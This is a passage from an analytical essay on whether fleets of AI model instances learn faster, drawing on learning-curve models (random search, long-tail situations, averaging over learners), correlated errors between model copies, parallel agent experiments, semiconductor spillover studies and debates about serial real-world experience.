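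High connectivity makes success unlikely because several random draws have to turn out well together. Suppose that γ is 1. If the cost of a cluster has already halved, a single new draw is half as likely to beat it. Three new draws are about an eighth as likely to beat it as a group, and ten are about a thousandth as likely. In general, each halving of the cost takes 2^(γd) times as many attempts as the last, and the cost falls as

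cost ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

The learning exponent is therefore 1 divided by the product of difficulty and connectivity.

| Difficulty × connectivity | Progress ratio | Growth in attempts needed to halve the cost | Cost after a thousandfold increase in attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 2-fold | 0.1% |
| 2 | 71% | 4-fold | 3.2% |
| 3 | 79% | 8-fold | 10% |
| 5 | 87% | 32-fold | 25% |
| 10 | 93% | 1,024-fold | 50% |

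A product of 3 gives almost exactly the familiar 80% curve. That is suggestive, but nobody has measured γ independently, so the match doesn't confirm the model. The number of components doesn't affect the long-run exponent, though a design with more parts takes longer to get past its slow start.

When some components of a design are more connected than others, bottlenecks appear. A component can improve when someone redesigns it or another part that affects it, and the easiest of these routes determines how fast it improves. After enough time, the slowest-improving component accounts for nearly all the remaining cost. McNerney and colleagues simulated three seven-component designs 50,000 times each. The cost fell fairly smoothly when four components tied for slowest, but when one was much slower than the rest, the cost stayed flat for long periods and then dropped sharply.

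A component that doesn't improve sets a floor on the total. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, split the cost of American coal power from 1882 to 2006 into its parts. The earliest plants turned less than 3% of the coal's energy into electricity. Average efficiency rose more than tenfold over the next 80 years, then stayed at about 32–34%. Construction costs fell until 1970. The price of coal fluctuated with no long-term trend. Even if construction costs started falling again, the price of coal would eventually determine the cost of electricity. AI work also has parts that don't improve, such as the time a client takes to answer a question.

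### What random search implies for a fleet

In this model, experience means attempts at something new. McNerney and colleagues treat cumulative output, investment, research spending and time as proxies for attempts, and note that the choice of proxy is disputed. A million AI instances that all used the best known method would add a lot of output but learn nothing.

Suppose a firm has tried 1,000 methods for a task with a difficulty of 3, and a million instances then try one new method each. The number of tries grows about a thousandfold, so the cost falls to 10% of what it was. If the results came in one at a time, the record would change about seven times. The first new try has roughly one chance in a thousand of beating the best method so far, and the millionth has about one in a million. The instances would therefore produce almost a million failures to find seven improvements. If the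 tries are jobs for customers, the customers bear part of the loss, and they may not accept it.

McNerney and colleagues concede that an intelligent designer who uses science, engineering knowledge and past designs should do better than random draws. Human engineers already search this way, so the industrial curves include whatever they gained by it. To learn along a steeper curve, AI systems would have to search more cleverly than those engineers did.

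The population of possible methods can also change. Evenson and Kislev (1976), in *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research*, treat applied research as search in a given distribution and basic research as whatever shifts that distribution. If both kinds of research continue at a constant level, technology eventually improves at the rate basic knowledge advances, and the amount of applied research determines only how far practice lags behind that knowledge. A large fleet that did only applied search would therefore close most of the gap quickly and then improve at the pace of basic science, unless it also sped up the science.

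Records of human research are at least consistent with search getting harder. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* presents an economic model in which researchers sample from probability distributions. It starts from the observation that, for three decades until the mid-1980s, the number of researchers kept growing while their patents stayed roughly constant. Productivity growth in American manufacturing did not rise with research employment either. If a patent requires beating the best existing method, random search would produce fewer patents per researcher over time. But patents don't measure ideas directly. The decline could also come from changes in how readily firms apply for patents, and applications rose sharply after the mid-1980s.

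### Meeting rare situations

A worker can also improve by having seen more kinds of case. Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, builds a general theory on this idea. Experience is the set of situations in which the learner already knows what to do, and skill is the probability that the next situation belongs to that set. In the simplest version, a learner masters a situation the first time it comes up and never forgets it. If situation k comes up with probability p_k, then

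share not yet mastered after D jobs = sum over k of p_k × (1 − p_k)^D

The factor (1 − p_k)^D is the chance that situation k has not come up in D jobs, and the p_k in front weights that chance by how often the situation comes up.

If all K situations are equally likely, every term is the same, and the sum is (1 − 1/K)^D, or approximately e^(−D/K). This curve is exponential, so after several times K jobs there is practically nothing left to learn.

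In most kinds of work some situations are common and many are rare. Novikov describes this with a Zipf distribution, in which the situation ranked k in frequency comes up with probability ζ × k^(−(1+β)). Here ζ (zeta) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and a smaller β (beta) means a longer tail. A shortcut gives the shape of the curve. After D jobs, the learner has almost certainly seen the situations with a probability well above 1/D and has probably not seen those well below it. The boundary lies at the rank where ζ × k^(−(1+β)) equals 1/D, so that rank grows as D^(1/(1+β)). The total probability of everything beyond rank k shrinks as k^(−β). Combining the two gives

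share not yet mastered ∝ D^(−β/(1+β))

So a long tail of situations produces a power law even though the learner masters each situation in one go. Novikov's full proof replaces the sum with an integral and also gives the constant. He reports that neural network theorists independently derived the same exponent, using units of skill instead of situations.

With β = 0.5 the exponent is 1/3, so each doubling of experience reduces unfamiliar cases by about 21%, close to the 20% reduction on an 80% learning curve. The most common situation then makes up 38% of all jobs, the tenth most common 1.2%, and the thousandth about one job in 80,000.

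### Does the millionth consultant see anything new?

We can use Novikov's formula to quantify Patel's doubt about the millionth consultant, because the share not yet mastered after D jobs is also the probability that the next job presents a situation new to the whole pool.

The table compares three imaginary lines of work. One has 423 equally common situations, a number I chose so that it matches the long tail with β = 0.5 after a thousand jobs. The last column has a much longer tail, with β = 0.1.

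| Jobs pooled | 423 equally likely situations | Long tail (β = 0.5) | Very long tail (β = 0.1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 9.4% | 9.4% | 60% |
| 2,000 | 0.9% | 7.5% | 56% |
| 10,000 | 0.0% | 4.4% | 48% |
| 100,000 | 0.0% | 2.0% | 39% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0% | 0.94% | 32% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.0% | 0.09% | 17% |

If consulting resembled the column with equally likely situations, Patel would be right about the fleet as well as the single instance. Ten thousand jobs would be enough, and the other 990,000 instances would add nothing.

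With the long tail, the millionth instance has just under a 1% chance of meeting something new. Anything new it met would be very rare, so on average that instance lowers the pool's share of unfamiliar cases by only about three parts in a billion. Yet the 999,000 instances after the first thousand together cut that share tenfold, from 9.4% to 0.94%. The first thousand instances meet about 140 different situations, and the full million meet about 14,000. Most of the situations added after the first thousand are too rare to matter individually, but together they account for the drop.

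The tenfold cut can matter more than it seems to. If a project involves twenty situations in a row and fails when any of them is unfamiliar, a pool with experience of a thousand jobs completes about 14% of projects unaided, and one with experience of a million completes about 83%. A client could hardly use the first pool without supervision but might well trust the second.

The tail in a real profession also ends somewhere. If the list in the middle column stopped after a thousand situations, even the rarest would come up about once in 80,000 jobs. A million jobs would cover practically all of them, and further experience would add almost nothing. Patel's question is therefore about how often rare cases occur in consulting. A large firm could estimate this by checking how often a new project raises a problem that appears nowhere in its records of old ones.

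One reply to Patel is that other jobs, research above all, have much longer tails, and that even the billionth copy of an AI researcher would come across things that all the others had missed. The right-hand column supports this, since one job in six still presents something new after a billion jobs. But learning is also slower in that column. Each doubling removes just 6% of the unfamiliar share, so going from a thousand jobs to a million only reduces it from 60% to 32%. A longer tail therefore keeps additional instances useful for longer but makes the fleet improve more slowly.

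The share of familiar cases is arguably the wrong measure for research, though. An unknown situation is a problem for a consultant, but it may lead a researcher to a discovery worth more than the thousands of routine experiments around it. That value doesn't depend on how often the situation will recur. Novikov's formula weights situations only by frequency, so it leaves out the value of finding what Patel called "something super important". If rare situations carry higher stakes, as a rare disease or a financial crash does, weighting each one by its stakes would lengthen the effective tail for consultants too.

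### Forgetting, slow learners and transfer

A learner who masters everything at first sight and never forgets is an idealisation, and Novikov relaxes it in several ways.

In one version, each encounter with a situation has probability w of teaching the learner to handle it and probability u of erasing that ability. Mastery then levels off at w/(w + u), which is 95% if learning is nineteen times as likely as erasure. Novikov links erasure to catastrophic forgetting, in which training a neural network on new examples destroys abilities it already had. A fleet that merges a million instances' lessons into one model would run that risk at every merge.

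Needing many examples of each situation delays the power law without changing its exponent. Suppose the learner has to encounter a situation a thousand times before mastering it. After a million jobs, the share not yet mastered in the long-tail example is 10.5%, about what a one-shot learner reaches after a thousand jobs. Pooling a million instances would only have made up for the slow learning. An equally slow learner working alone would take a thousand times as long as a one-shot learner to master the same share of situations.

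A laboratory can also choose what its model practises, whereas an employee mostly takes the work that arrives. Novikov works out the best training mix for four situations that make up 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of the real work. With only two training examples, the model masters 57.5% of the work on average if the mix copies the real proportions, against 43.8% if the mix is equal. With twenty examples, the equal mix is better, at 99.7% against 97.6%. The best mix leaves out the rarest situation when examples are scarce, but gives rare cases nearly as much practice as common ones when examples are plentiful. A large fleet has plenty of examples, so its owner would gain by training on rare cases far more often than they arise. This works only for situations that somebody has already recorded or can simulate.

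Novikov's model treats each situation as either mastered or not, which he acknowledges leaves out generalisation, the transfer of skill between situations, and interference between them. The lack of transfer is the most serious limitation. A consultant who has handled one hostile merger is better prepared for the next, even when the details differ. If lessons transfer, many rare situations become variants of a few common types, the effective tail shortens, and the fleet improves faster than in the table. Generalisation is also much of what people want from machine learning. The table describes a fleet that learns by collecting cases, so it can be badly wrong for a system that generalises well.

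### Averaging over different learners

Psychologists have their own version of Wright's law, the power law of practice. Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom proposed that performance on a task improves as a power function of the number of times a person has done it. To explain this, Rosenbloom and Newell (1982) suggested in *Learning by Chunking* that people learn by storing groups of items as single units, or chunks. They built a limited version of the theory into a computer program and gave it a reaction-time task with 1,023 possible choices. With practice, the program needed fewer steps to respond. Improvement slows as chunks get larger because a large pattern recurs less often than the small ones inside it. This explanation is close to Novikov's, with patterns in place of situations.

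In 2000 Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort challenged the law itself, arguing that individual people follow exponential curves and that the power law appears when researchers average over them. Evans, Brown and colleagues, in *Refining the Law of Practice*, now treat this as settled and describe the early support for a power law as an artefact of averaging. With prolonged practice, each repetition closes a smaller percentage of the remaining gap on a power curve but not on an exponential one, as *Power laws of learning and forgetting* points out.

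Averaging makes the group's rate of improvement fall because quick learners, who account for most of the early improvement, reach their limit first. The remaining gap is then due to the slow learners, so the average gap closes more slowly even though no individual's rate has changed.

The mathematics is exact in one convenient case. Let each person's gap after t repetitions be e^(−λt), where the rate λ (lambda) differs between people and follows an exponential distribution with mean θ (theta), so that most people are slow and a few are very fast. The average gap is then

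average gap after t repetitions = 1 / (1 + θt)

This is Muth's formula for random search, with θt in place of t. If the mean rate is 1% per repetition, the group's average gap is 50% after 100 repetitions and 10% after 900. A person who learns at that rate has a gap of 37% after 100 repetitions and practically none after 900. Other exponents come from a gamma distribution of rates, which includes the exponential distribution as a special case. Novikov cites evidence that learning rates follow a gamma distribution in data on cognitive training and on the time workers take for assembly operations.

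Even the exponential is too simple for many tasks. It implies that the speed-up is greatest at the start and declines steadily, but Evans and colleagues point to clear exceptions. In *Refining the Law of Practice*, they compared the candidate formulas again, allowing for the fact that more flexible formulas fit any data more easily. They favoured a delayed exponential, in which learning starts slowly before the exponential improvement sets in, for a clear majority of the experimental tasks. Others look for several rates of improvement within one learner. In *Human learning*, Karl Newell (not Allen Newell), Mayer-Kress and Liu compare the power law with a sum of exponentials with different time scales.

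For AI, the relevant version is the sum over rates within one learner, because the instances of one model are identical copies and don't differ as people do. A job still consists of many skills that take different amounts of practice. If each skill follows an exponential, a pooled fleet would finish the quick ones almost at once. A skill that closes 1% of its gap with each job is complete, for practical purposes, after 500 jobs. A million instances would do those jobs within minutes or hours, leaving only the skills with the lowest rates to improve.

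The average over all skills could still follow a power law as long as there were slower and slower skills left to learn. We can't tell from human experiments how many such skills there are, because a skill that takes a million repetitions makes no visible progress in a laboratory session. A company that published an average over all its customers' tasks might therefore show a smooth power law while most individual tasks had stopped improving. A customer who used that average to forecast one of those tasks would overestimate its future improvement.

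### What the shape of a curve can reveal

When the product of difficulty and connectivity is 3, McNerney and colleagues' formula for average cost is (1 + t/t₀)^(−1/3), where t₀ sets the length of the slow start. Averaging exponentials over a suitable gamma distribution gives exactly the same expression, and Novikov's long tail with β = 0.5 approaches the same line on a log-log plot. No measurement of the average curve, however precise, could distinguish the first two models, and it could hardly distinguish the third from them after the early part. In Clancy's case, outside science and growing demand also produce a Wright curve, without any learning.

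Novikov concludes that nobody can infer the structure of a learning system from its learning curve. He also claims that the curve's shape mainly reflects the environment, with uniform environments producing exponentials and long tails of situations producing power laws. His conclusion weakens this claim, because if learners with different rates produce the same power law as a long tail of situations, the curve alone is no better evidence about the environment than about the learner.

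A straight line on a log-log plot over many doublings rules out a single exponential process, such as mastering a few hundred equally likely situations. A curve that bends downwards towards complete mastery suggests that the learner is running out of new cases to learn. These inferences need data over a wide range of experience, and Novikov notes that power laws and exponentials become clearly different only at long times. Many of the industrial series are far too short to show the difference.

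The curve alone can't distinguish these mechanisms, but other data can. If improvement comes from random search, progress consists of a few identifiable changes in method, separated by long runs of failed attempts. If it comes from the long tail, errors concentrate on unfamiliar cases, and the learner handles familiar ones about as well early on as later. If it comes from averaging, the power law disappears when each skill is plotted separately. McNerney and colleagues propose another test, for products. Engineers already chart which parts of a design affect which others, so one could calculate a technology's complexity from the chart and check whether complex technologies have smaller exponents. The comparison would have to assume that difficulty varies little between technologies or averages out.

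A company that runs a fleet could make these checks more easily than most, since it can log every attempt, situation and outcome by skill. Its next step would depend on what limits improvement. A fleet limited by search needs room to experiment and new ideas, one limited by rare cases needs customers whose problems differ, and one held back by a few slow skills needs practice on those skills.

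## Do many instances working at once learn as much as one working for longer?

Wright's formula depends only on cumulative experience, so it gives the same result for a million instances working for one day as for one instance working for a million days, or about 2,700 years. Whether real learning behaves this way depends on what the instances are learning.

The equivalence holds in two of the models that produce power laws. In random search, the cheapest of a million methods is the same whether a firm tries them one after another or all at once. In the long-tail model, the share of situations that the pool hasn't encountered depends only on the total number of jobs. Both models assume that the tries are independent and that no lesson requires an earlier one.

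One experiment with AI agents seems to show the same equivalence. In *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026), ten agents answered HotpotQA benchmark questions and stored their successful attempts, and rules drawn from them, in a shared memory. After 50 questions per agent, the success rate was 0.62. A single agent needed all 500 questions to reach the same rate. However, the published rate is that of the last agent in each round, which could already read what the other nine had stored in that round, so the ten were not working at once. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that one agent's notes are about as useful to another agent as to the agent that wrote them. Even that is uncertain, because a success rate measured on 50 questions has a standard error of about 0.07.

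### Lessons that build on earlier lessons

Suppose any change to a working method has a one in ten chance of cutting its cost by 5%. An instance that tries a hundred changes in sequence, keeping each one that works, finds about ten improvements and ends at about 60% of the starting cost. A hundred instances that each try one change to the original method also find about ten improvements. If these affect separate steps, the firm can combine them and again reach about 60%. If they are ten alternative versions of the same step, it can keep only one, and the cost is 95%. Most designs fall between these two cases because a change to one part alters the parts connected to it, as in McNerney and colleagues' model.

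If some share f of the learning has to happen in sequence, extra instances cannot speed up learning by more than a factor of 1/f. If f is 5%, a million instances learn at most twenty times as fast as one. Computer scientists call the same limit on parallel programs Amdahl's law.

In software work, splitting a job among agents can hurt when its parts depend on each other. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) compares one agent that handles a whole job with agents that each receive a single requirement and work without knowing about the others. On examples with contradictory requirements, when agents could debug against reference tests, the single agent passed 98% of the time and the separate agents 38%. Letting a second agent start from the first one's finished code recovered much of the overall gap between the two set-ups and used about the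 same number of tokens. Giving both agents a second turn used significantly more tokens with no discernible gain, so the work needed only a short sequence. Merging lessons from a fleet could raise the same problem, since two lessons can each be right for a different customer but contradict each other in a shared model.

### A million copies with the same blind spots

Copies of one model tend to try the same things and make the same mistakes, so their observations overlap. Statisticians measure the overlap with an effective sample size. Suppose n observations each have variance v, and any two of them have correlation r. The variance of their average is then (v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r). For independent observations it would be v/n, so the correlated ones are worth only

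effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. As n grows, this approaches 1/r and goes no higher. If r is 0.01, a million observations are worth about 100.

| Observations | r = 0.001 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9.9 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 91 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 909 | 99 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 999 | 100 | 10 | 2.0 |

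If learning on an 80% curve depended on the effective number of observations, a million observations with a correlation of 0.01 would reduce the cost to 22.7% of its starting value instead of 1.2%.

Survey researchers have long used this correction because people in one household resemble each other. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, apply it to repeated answers from one language model and list its assumptions. The attempts must be interchangeable, with the same chance of success. The correlation between them must stay above zero as attempts are added, but it can differ from pair to pair, because the average can be used as r. The checker that marks each attempt right or wrong must be accurate.

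The formula is also exact only for an average, such as the model's success rate on a problem. It doesn't cap a search for one good solution when a reliable checker can recognise it, because every attempt then helps. Bay and Yearick show that if success rates across problems follow a beta distribution, the share of problems still unsolved after n attempts falls as a power of n. Averaging over problems thus gives a power law, as averaging over learners did. Without a checker, the fleet has to pick an answer by some rule, such as taking the most common one. Bay and Yearick find that this vote settles within a few dozen attempts, and that more attempts then only increase the model's confidence in its answer, right or wrong.

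Measured correlations between copies are far above 0.01. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven open-weight models to judge whether an answer matched a reference answer. Each model judged 250 items ten times under each of three prompts. On the part of the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation between judgments of the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. Ten judgments were worth 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, and by the formula no number of judgments would have been worth more than two.

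Using models from different companies helps less than the number of models suggests, because their errors are correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and finds an average correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. By the formula, the three models together were worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong, so the problem may grow as models improve.

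Even so, some variety is better than none. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) found that two agents with different set-ups could match or beat sixteen identical ones, using small models of seven or eight billion parameters. Varying only the agents' personas helped less. On a set of school mathematics problems, sixteen agents with different personas reached 92.1% accuracy by voting, compared with 89.7% for sixteen that shared one.

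None of these experiments measured the correlation between instances working for different customers, which matters most here. Answers to the same question are an extreme case. Bay and Yearick trace nearly all the correlation to differences in difficulty between problems, and almost none to one attempt influencing another. A fleet that spreads its attempts over a million different problems therefore avoids most of the cap. The remaining correlation comes from mistakes that all the copies make everywhere, such as trusting a client's own cost estimates. A correlation of 0.01 means that 1% of the variation in results comes from something all the instances share, which is plausible for a million copies of the same weights.

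### Waiting for outcomes and for the next update

An instance can learn from a job only after someone finds out how it went, and the other instances can use the lesson only after the laboratory adds it to the shared model.

The consulting firm has a million instances and an 80% curve. If the laboratory updates the model once a month, the instances do all of the first month's work at the starting cost, whereas instant updates would have brought the month's average down to 52% of that cost. After a year the delay hardly matters, with the cost at 18.1% instead of 17.6%. If a project takes six months to show whether it worked, the curve shifts to the right without changing shape, so the cost stays at its starting value for half a year and reaches 22% by the end of the year.

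Delays slow learning far more when lessons build on one another. If each of ten lessons needs the result of the one before, and each result takes six months, the ten lessons take five years, however many instances are running.

Machine learning has a well-studied version of this limit. A neural network learns in steps. At each step the training program takes a batch of examples, works out which change to the weights would reduce the errors on them, and makes a small change in that direction. A larger batch gives a more accurate direction, and different machines can process different parts of it at the same time. Beyond a certain size, though, the direction is already accurate enough, and further examples hardly reduce the number of steps. McCandlish and colleagues, in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018), called this size the critical batch size. In their model, with B for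 the batch size and B_crit for the critical one,

steps needed = minimum steps × (1 + B_crit / B)

At the critical batch size, training takes twice the minimum number of steps. With a much larger batch, it takes almost the minimum, and nearly all the extra examples are wasted.

They predicted the critical size from the "gradient noise scale", which measures how much the update directions from single examples vary, relative to the strength of the average direction. When they trained networks with a wide range of batch sizes, the prediction was right to within about a factor of ten, for critical sizes from 20 to more than 10 million examples.

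Suppose the critical batch for lessons from work is 10,000 jobs and the laboratory updates its model once a day. A fleet that finishes 100,000 jobs a day needs 10% more updates than the minimum number. A fleet a hundred times larger, which finishes ten million jobs a day, needs only 0.1% more than the minimum, so it reaches the same skill only about 9% sooner. To get full value from those ten million jobs, the laboratory would have to update its model about a thousand times a day, and job results would have to arrive that quickly.

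The critical size for on-the-job learning is unknown, and the range that McCandlish and colleagues found is wide enough to be consistent with almost any view of large fleets. They also found that the noise scale varied significantly over a training run, which suggests that the useful amount of parallel work depends on how good the model already is. A model that still makes common mistakes probably needs few examples to identify what to fix. Once only rare mistakes are left, the signal is fainter and a larger fleet may be useful.

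### Agents that share what they find

Recent experiments have run many agents on a single hard problem, with and without a way to exchange findings. The agents' weights don't change, so what they learn is saved only in text and files. The experiments are still the closest available comparison of parallel work with longer work.

In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 12 long tasks with automatic scoring, from speeding up chip software to writing formal proofs. Each agent ran on Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, for 12 hours. For each task, the researchers ran about 100 agents that worked alone and ten teams of ten. Team members could post and read notes on a shared forum, and nobody assigned the work.

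Adding agents that worked alone soon stopped helping. The best of 50 had already achieved between 81% and 100% of the gain that 100 brought. Wang and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The best of N independent agents then scores about

μ + σ × √(2 ln N)

On average, the best attempt is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean with ten agents, 2.5 with a hundred and 4.9 with a million. Making the same attempts one after another would do no better, because the agents learn nothing from each other's attempts. Either way, the gain grows slowly with the number of attempts.

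Sharing raised the average score. On a task of classifying the nodes of a network, single agents averaged 52.1 points out of 100, the best of ten separate agents averaged 69.1, and teams of ten averaged 79.0. The average team beat the best of ten separate agents on 8 of the 12 tasks, using the same number of agents for the same time. With 100 agents, the best of ten teams beat the best of 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. That last comparison uses a single maximum for each side of each task, so the size of the lead is less certain than which side was ahead.

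Sharing among more agents did not keep improving results. On the four tasks Wang and colleagues tested, one team of 100 lost to the best of ten teams of ten by 8% to 30%, and on two tasks it scored below the best of 100 agents working alone. A single team produces only one result, with no others to choose from. They also cite earlier research in which large groups, of people and of language models, tended to converge on one solution and stop exploring. In the formula for effective sample size, the forum spreads good ideas but also raises r. A laboratory that merges every lesson into one set of weights is in effect running one very large team, and it might do better to keep several versions of the model that learn separately for a while.

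Giving one agent more time helped the least. On the network task, an agent averaged 52.0 points after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. Two agents that worked for six hours each with a shared forum used the same total time and scored 5.4 points higher.

*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looked at why long runs stall. It compared one agent, four separate agents and a team of four on four similar tasks, with the same total spending. Progress levelled off in every set-up. Agents made smaller edits as their records of past attempts grew. On a programming-contest problem, the edits shrank from around 100 lines to a few.

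Their remedy was to periodically delete all the agents' records and restart from the best solution so far. They tested it on the contest problem, starting from a point where the agents had already stalled. Thirty more attempts with the records intact improved the single agent's solution by 1.6% and the team's by 1.4%. Restarting instead improved them by 4.5% and 9.2%, at little more than half the cost. Results varied widely between repeated runs, with a standard deviation of 6.9 points on the team's 9.2%, but restarts led to a new best solution in 32 of 36 cases across the four tasks.

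So the stall came from how the agents carried their experience forward, and sequential progress was still possible. Each restart built on the result of the previous round, which four agents working once in parallel cannot do. The restarts also show that a long record of failures can make an agent that has to read it perform worse. Pooling every instance's notes would cause the same problem on a far larger scale unless something picked out the few useful ones.

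### What chip makers learn from one another

*Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) directly measures how much one producer of memory chips gains from another's experience. Learning in this industry shows up as higher yield. Early in a chip's life, as much as 90% of the output can be faulty, and with experience that share can fall below 10%. The data are quarterly shipments for 32 firms from 1974 to 1992, covering seven generations of chip.

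They had no data on costs. Instead they assumed that firms compete by choosing how much to produce, so that a firm's cost can be worked out from the market price, its market share and the response of demand to price. They then let each firm's experience be a weighted sum:

experience = own output + α × output of other firms in the same country + γ × output of firms abroad

All three outputs are cumulative. If α and γ are both 0, firms learn only from their own work. If both are 1, all firms worldwide share one learning curve.

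α averaged 0.28 and γ 0.32, and costs fell by about 20% with each doubling of experience. A firm therefore learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as from a rival making one, whether the rival was domestic or foreign. Rivals still contributed more in total because together they made more than three times as many chips as any one firm.

If a firm has made 10% of all the chips of one kind, and learns 0.3 times as much from a rival's chip as from one of its own, its experience equals 37% of the world total. On an 80% curve, its cost is 34% lower than if it learned only from its own chips, and 38% higher than if it learned fully from every chip.

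These results depend on the assumptions. Assuming that demand is less sensitive to price lowered the weights to 0.19 and 0.23, and assuming that it is more sensitive raised them to 0.35 and 0.40. Adding a steady time trend cut the estimated learning rate for one generation of chip from 18% to 1%, which shows how hard it is to separate the effect of experience from the effect of time.

Later studies reached broadly similar results. Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, found significant learning from rivals in another type of memory chip, though firms learned mostly from their own output. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, studied contract chip makers from 2004 to 2019 and estimated a learning rate of about 22%, with substantial learning across borders. Their data show only which country each plant is in, so they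 had to treat each country as one firm. They suspect that firms share much of this knowledge deliberately, through licences, joint research and shared customers, and note that firms can also withhold it.

Learning less from other instances' jobs than from its own matters much less for an instance in a fleet than correlation between instances, which caps the value of the whole fleet. If an instance learned only 0.3 times as much from the others' jobs as from its own, its cost on an 80% curve would be at most 47% higher than with perfect pooling, whatever the fleet's size. This is equivalent to losing fewer than two doublings of experience.

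Copies of one model should also do better than 0.3 among themselves, since they are more like the plants of one company than like rival firms. Irwin and Klenow had no data on plants, but they quote IBM engineers who reported that a breakthrough at one plant quickly reached the others, and a study of Japanese chip makers in which yields often depended on conditions at the particular plant. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Hatch and Mowery, 1998) found that a firm loses some of what it has learned when it moves a new process to another site. It also found that yields rose because engineers deliberately worked on them, not as a by-product of volume. An AI company would similarly have to work at learning from the fleet's jobs.

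The evidence is less settled on whether experience survives a change of product. Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one generation of chip helped noticeably with the next in only two of seven cases. Gruber found that such carry-over was widespread, and Goldberg and colleagues found that experience with one technology helped with others in the same plant. AI laboratories face the same question because they replace their models every few months. They can train a new model on the old one's records, but it would have to relearn any lessons stored only in the old model's weights.

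### Does real-world experience have to wait for the calendar?

Some people argue that the pace of real-world interaction limits how fast AI systems can learn. The most developed version of this argument is in Reed's (2026) essay *The Goodhart Singularity*, which carries its own warning about "bombastic claims". Reed disputes the idea that AI systems that automate AI research could become superintelligent inside a data centre. He argues that getting good at most things requires practice, that practice requires a source of problems, and that the only such source is "arduous interaction with the real world in serial time".

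Programming is an exception that makes his argument clearer. The internet is full of actual code, but for most other work it has only descriptions and advice. He writes that there is "no Github for closing a Series B", meaning there is no public record of the steps companies take to raise money from investors. A model trained on descriptions and advice learns to write good advice about a task without learning to do it.

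Reed takes up three replies. The first is that future models will need far less data. He answers that for most tasks the relevant data doesn't exist, so learning from data more efficiently wouldn't help. The second is that AI systems could practise in simulations. He answers that they could not tell whether they were improving, and cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the software fixes that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a standard programming test. He adds that many outcomes depend on what customers want, which no simulation can reveal before the customers choose. The third is that automated researchers could design a learning method so good that a model using it would learn any job within moments of release. Reed doubts that they could tell a good method from a bad one without testing it on a varied set of real problems.

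Some of these answers are stronger than others. The SWE-bench figure shows that a proxy overstates skill, but models can still learn something from a flawed proxy. The argument about data assumes that skill transfers little from one kind of work to another. Reed offers some evidence for that, such as the week an engineer spends on each new training exercise, but he says he may be mischaracterising how well such training generalises. Companies also hold records of their own past work, which contain experience already gathered in serial time, and Reed himself expects the owners of such data to gain power.

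The largest gap in Reed's argument is the step from "real world" to "serial". He gives reasons to think that experience must come from outside the data centre, but a laboratory could still collect that experience in parallel. A thousand instances that each help a different company raise money produce a thousand outcomes in the time one instance takes to produce one. His conclusion, that progress will come through deployment across the economy, is close to Patel's "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". Calendar time is a hard limit only for outcomes that take years or for events that rarely happen, such as winning a presidential election.

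A better argument for serial time, which Reed doesn't make, is that jobs done in the same period share that period's conditions. Suppose a million instances approve loans in one year, and 1% of the variation in results comes from the state of the economy. Then r is 0.01, and the million loans contain about as much information about the average risk of default as 100 independent ones. A second million loans in the same year would add almost nothing, but a million in another year would add as much information as about 100 more independent loans.

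A laboratory can partly solve this problem by randomly assigning two lending methods within the same year. The economy affects both groups alike, so the difference between their results is informative even though the average is not. But if there was no recession that year, the comparison can't show which method would do better in one.

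## Do learning curves end in a plateau?

In Wright's formula, cost keeps falling as experience accumulates. An AI fleet could still stop improving if its instances shared the same blind spots. But factories also report plateaus, where more experience brings no measurable gain, for reasons unrelated to copied workers. The economist Jovanovic (1995) describes learning by its speed and its total scope, which is a learner's highest eventual efficiency divided by its starting efficiency. A pure power law like Wright's has unlimited scope.

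### Plateaus in factories, and decades without one

*In Search of the Production Steady State* (McCarthy, 2020) analysed the labour hours for each unit of a commercial vehicle programme. The hours fell steeply at first and levelled off at around unit 200. From unit 201 to unit 538 they averaged 364 per vehicle, with a standard deviation of 14 and no visible trend. Cumulative output grew 2.7-fold over those units, so the hours would have fallen by 27% on an 80% curve, and by 7% even on a 95% curve. At unit 539 the hours jumped.

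Baloff (1970) reports that new processes at a steel company also typically followed the learning curve until they reached a steady state. Flattening is a practical problem for people who estimate the cost of weapons, and *A New Learning Curve for Department of Defense Acquisition Programs* (Elshaw, 2021) offers a different formula to account for it.

Some plateaus are temporary. Hirschmann describes an oil refinery where the labour spent on maintenance fell from 1949 and seemed to level off by 1956, but was back on the old trend by 1958. He also cites a Cornell University study, probably Conway and Schultz's from 1959, of two products that seemed to have reached a plateau. Both improved further after another firm took over their manufacture.

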